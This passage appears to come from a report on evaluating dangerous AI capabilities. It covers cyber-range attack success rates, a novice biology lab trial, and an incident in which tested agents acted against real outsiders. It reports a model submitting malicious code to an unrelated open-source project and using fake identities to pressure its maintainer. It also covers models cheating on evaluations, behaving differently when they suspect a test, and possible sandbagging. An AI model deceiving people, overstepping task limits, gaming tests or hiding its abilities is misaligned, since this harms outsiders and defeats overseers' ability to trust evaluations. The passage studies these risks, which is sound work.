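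AISI's May results in the table come from Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026), and the number of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts comes from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The last column gives the range of true success rates consistent with each result, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Range | Attacks completed | 95% confidence interval |
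|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The improvement on The Last Ones between April and May could be due to chance, but the rise from no successes by GPT-5.6 Sol to 12 out of 12 is probably a real gain in ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

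These ranges are still easier to attack than a well-defended company. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching Zero Energy and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. On the April range, the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. This matters because a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only if the victim doesn't lock it out after the first failure.

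*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes adding AI defenders that watch the network and respond to intrusions. Without these defenders, attacking agents succeeded 41–100% of the time, even on exercises built for professional and military training. Adding them would make the test more realistic but its scores harder to compare over time. If the defenders improved as fast as the attackers, the success rate could stay flat while the attackers became more dangerous to a company with ordinary defences.

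AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what someone could do with the public versions, though they may indicate what attackers will have soon. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download and modify, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, a trial without safeguards is a reasonable forecast of what an attacker could run at home within a year.

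### Novices in a laboratory

The best way to find out whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work is to test them in a laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

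For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Three tasks made up the core of the process. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

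Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = .059), and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a model that pooled all five tasks, AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by an estimated 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, was 0.74 to 2.62.

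The trial was too small because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate the internet group achieved, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

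The 73% is close to the detection rate in the worked example. Suppose someone initially saw a 30% chance that AI triples a novice's odds and a 70% chance that it makes no difference. With a 5% false-alarm rate, finding no significant difference should lower the 30% to 11%. If the possible effect were a doubling instead, the 30% would fall only to 22%. The pooled estimate is more informative because it uses all five tasks, and Hong and colleagues say it probably rules out an average effect above 2.6-fold.

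That limit applies to models from the middle of 2025. Participants could use GPT-5 only from the seventh week, and the trial did not include specialised biology tools. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. The results of a laboratory trial will usually be out of date by the time anyone can use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating theirs as an estimate of the worst case.

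### Why high scores gave novices so little help

Hong and colleagues chose the models in the trial for their high scores on written biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Leading models were already outscoring experts on such tests. If the scores carried over to a novice's work, the AI group should have had a clear advantage.

One likely reason it didn't is that experts write the questions in precise technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, the models often gave wrong answers about which pieces of DNA and which materials to use. The AI group placed its first orders for materials sooner, but was about as likely as the internet group to order the right ones.

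Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who had never tried the work with AI would therefore have overestimated its value in a survey.

In hacking, an AI agent can type the commands itself, without relying on a beginner to carry out its instructions. This may be why the cyber ranges show rapid progress while the laboratory trial found little effect. But the trials also used models from different periods, and the ranges measure what AI can do alone rather than how much it helps a person. Comparing the two fields would require a trial of novice hackers with and without AI, or a laboratory that an AI agent could operate.

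### Stand-ins and scarce experts

Researchers have to replace the most harmful parts of the work with safe substitutes. Hong and colleagues used a type of virus common in gene therapy research, and ran the stages as separate tasks. They supplied the laboratory and materials, and simplified some of the work. Someone who succeeded at every task might still be unable to set up a laboratory, buy the materials and complete a whole project.

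The trial was harder than real life in other ways. Participants couldn't ask anyone for help or study at home, and they had only eight weeks, whereas a determined person could spend years on the work. The trial could therefore overstate or understate what a novice could do outside it.

Experts might gain more from AI than novices, because they can spot its errors, but they are much harder to recruit. A trial the size of Hong's would need about 150 trained biologists to give up four hours a day for eight weeks. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work either had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. Real attackers are even less likely to take part. Without them, a forecaster must guess how much a model would add to the skills of a capable criminal group, which may be the more worrying case.

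A shortage of experts also makes AI scores harder to interpret. AISI's 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is an estimate, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. An AI's success on a range would be much stronger evidence of danger if the range took experts 60 hours than if it took them ten.

### When a trial reaches outsiders

A trial on the open internet is more realistic, but it can affect people who never agreed to take part. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one such case from July 2026, when AISI was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs of seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and disabled the developers' safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

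In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer caught the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

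AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. The agents had not escaped their sandbox, since the internet connection was part of the design.

Mistakes in the test contributed to agents going beyond the task. Some instructions wrongly prohibited the intended solution, so the task appeared impossible within the rules. In seven of ten runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had all the information they needed.

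Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. A forecaster shouldn't treat this as a precise rate, because the runs were not independent and one bad run could lead to others. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

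AISI has since stopped giving agents internet access by default in its cyber tests. It is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, along with checks that every task has a legitimate solution. These changes protect outsiders but make the tests less realistic, because an agent that can't look things up or download tools may do worse than one in the hands of a real attacker. They could also hide the kind of conduct that AISI discovered by accident in its July test, which was meant to measure hacking skill. The test's most important finding was that a model would deceive real people to finish a task.

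A test planned as offline can still harm outsiders. Anthropic found four incidents in which a testing partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a case in which a model couldn't reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack. It went online, found a real website with the same name and broke into that instead.

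### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. A model may fail because it lacks an ability or because the researchers gave it poor instructions, an unsuitable scaffold or too little computing time. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

AISI limited each of its April runs to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached the limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it, so the model's average of 22 out of 32 steps is a lower bound. AISI later found that raising such limits changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the best models appear to be improving. A forecaster who extends a trend from trials with a fixed token limit could therefore misjudge both.

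In Hong's trial, the novices had to elicit the AI's capabilities themselves, and many made little effort to do so. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image of their work. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use might not have helped. Better prompting might have helped, but the trial can't show by how much. The trial measured what AI does for ordinary beginners, which is useful for predicting how many people might misuse a model but less useful for predicting what the most skilled user could achieve.

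Tests can also overstate what a model can do. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the flag by exploiting a fault in the test receives credit for an attack it might not manage on a real network. Researchers therefore need to read records of what the model did before they accept either a success or a failure.

### Models that suspect a test

After the July incident, AISI built a simulated version of it to test whether other models would behave the same way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models hacking challenges in 100 scenarios, each with a clear target and a record of earlier failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also checked whether the models claimed, correctly, in their written reasoning that the responses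 from their software tools were fake.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that tool responses were fake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

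GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret. If a model believes it is in a simulation, it may do things it wouldn't do to a real person, and the test will overstate the danger. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that the attacks broke the task's rules even in a simulation. Mythos 5 had also described the real people it attacked in July as simulated, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation isn't a reliable safeguard.

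A model that suspects its conduct is being tested could instead behave better than usual. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of its runs. Anthropic's newer models suspected a test much more often and attacked far less. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test.

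The results so far can't settle this disagreement because the newer models differ from Mythos 5 in both training and awareness of being tested. It would help to vary how realistic the test looks to a single model and see whether its behavior changes. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how often its models notice a test but says little about how this affects what they do. In the company's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice or action, up from 32–36% for three earlier models.

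Tests that a model won't recognise are difficult to build. AISI once placed an AI agent in a sandbox and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Asking a model what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, and edited its notes to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they let it continue the task instead, it attacked every time, even with all 16 pieces included. It still attacked in three of 25 runs after they also added a section telling it not to.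 Wernimont and Campbell would call the model's answers a sign and its conduct a sample, and only the sample revealed that it would attack.

A low attack rate can also reflect a lack of skill. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but when it stopped short, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to carry out the attack, whereas Opus 5 mainly cited harm or the limits of the task. The two models have almost the same score, but a more capable successor to GPT-5.5 is more likely to be dangerous than a more capable successor to Opus 5.

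### Looking worse instead of better

Job applicants almost always try to look better than they are. They prepare, they work harder while someone is watching, and some get coaching. Employers can therefore assume that a test score is, if anything, too high, and that someone who fails probably can't do the task.

In a trial of dangerous capability, a low score makes a model look good. A model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested, much like a job applicant on best behaviour. It may also hide a skill, which researchers call sandbagging. Either behaviour makes the model look safer than it is. People rarely hide skills, though a conscript might fail a medical on purpose. Hiring research offers little help with detecting hidden skills, because employers rarely need to do so.

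AISI's July test and its follow-up provide evidence about how the models behave. They don't show that any of the models concealed their ability to hack, and the steep rise in range scores suggests that the newest ones were not hiding much of it. But undetected concealment, known as sandbagging, would look the same as a real lack of ability, so AISI has tested ten methods for detecting it.

Even a small chance of sandbagging limits how reassuring a trial can be. Return to the 1,000 models of which 300 are dangerous, and suppose that a quarter of those 300 would deliberately fail. Now make the trial perfect in every other way, so that it detects all the remaining 225 and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model with a negative result is dangerous is:

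75 / (75 + 700) = .10

This is hardly better than the 12% from the original trial, which missed 30% of dangerous models by ordinary error. Repeating the perfect trial would not lower the figure, because the same 75 models would fail again. To lower it, researchers would have to expose the deception or get the models to perform whether or not they cooperate.
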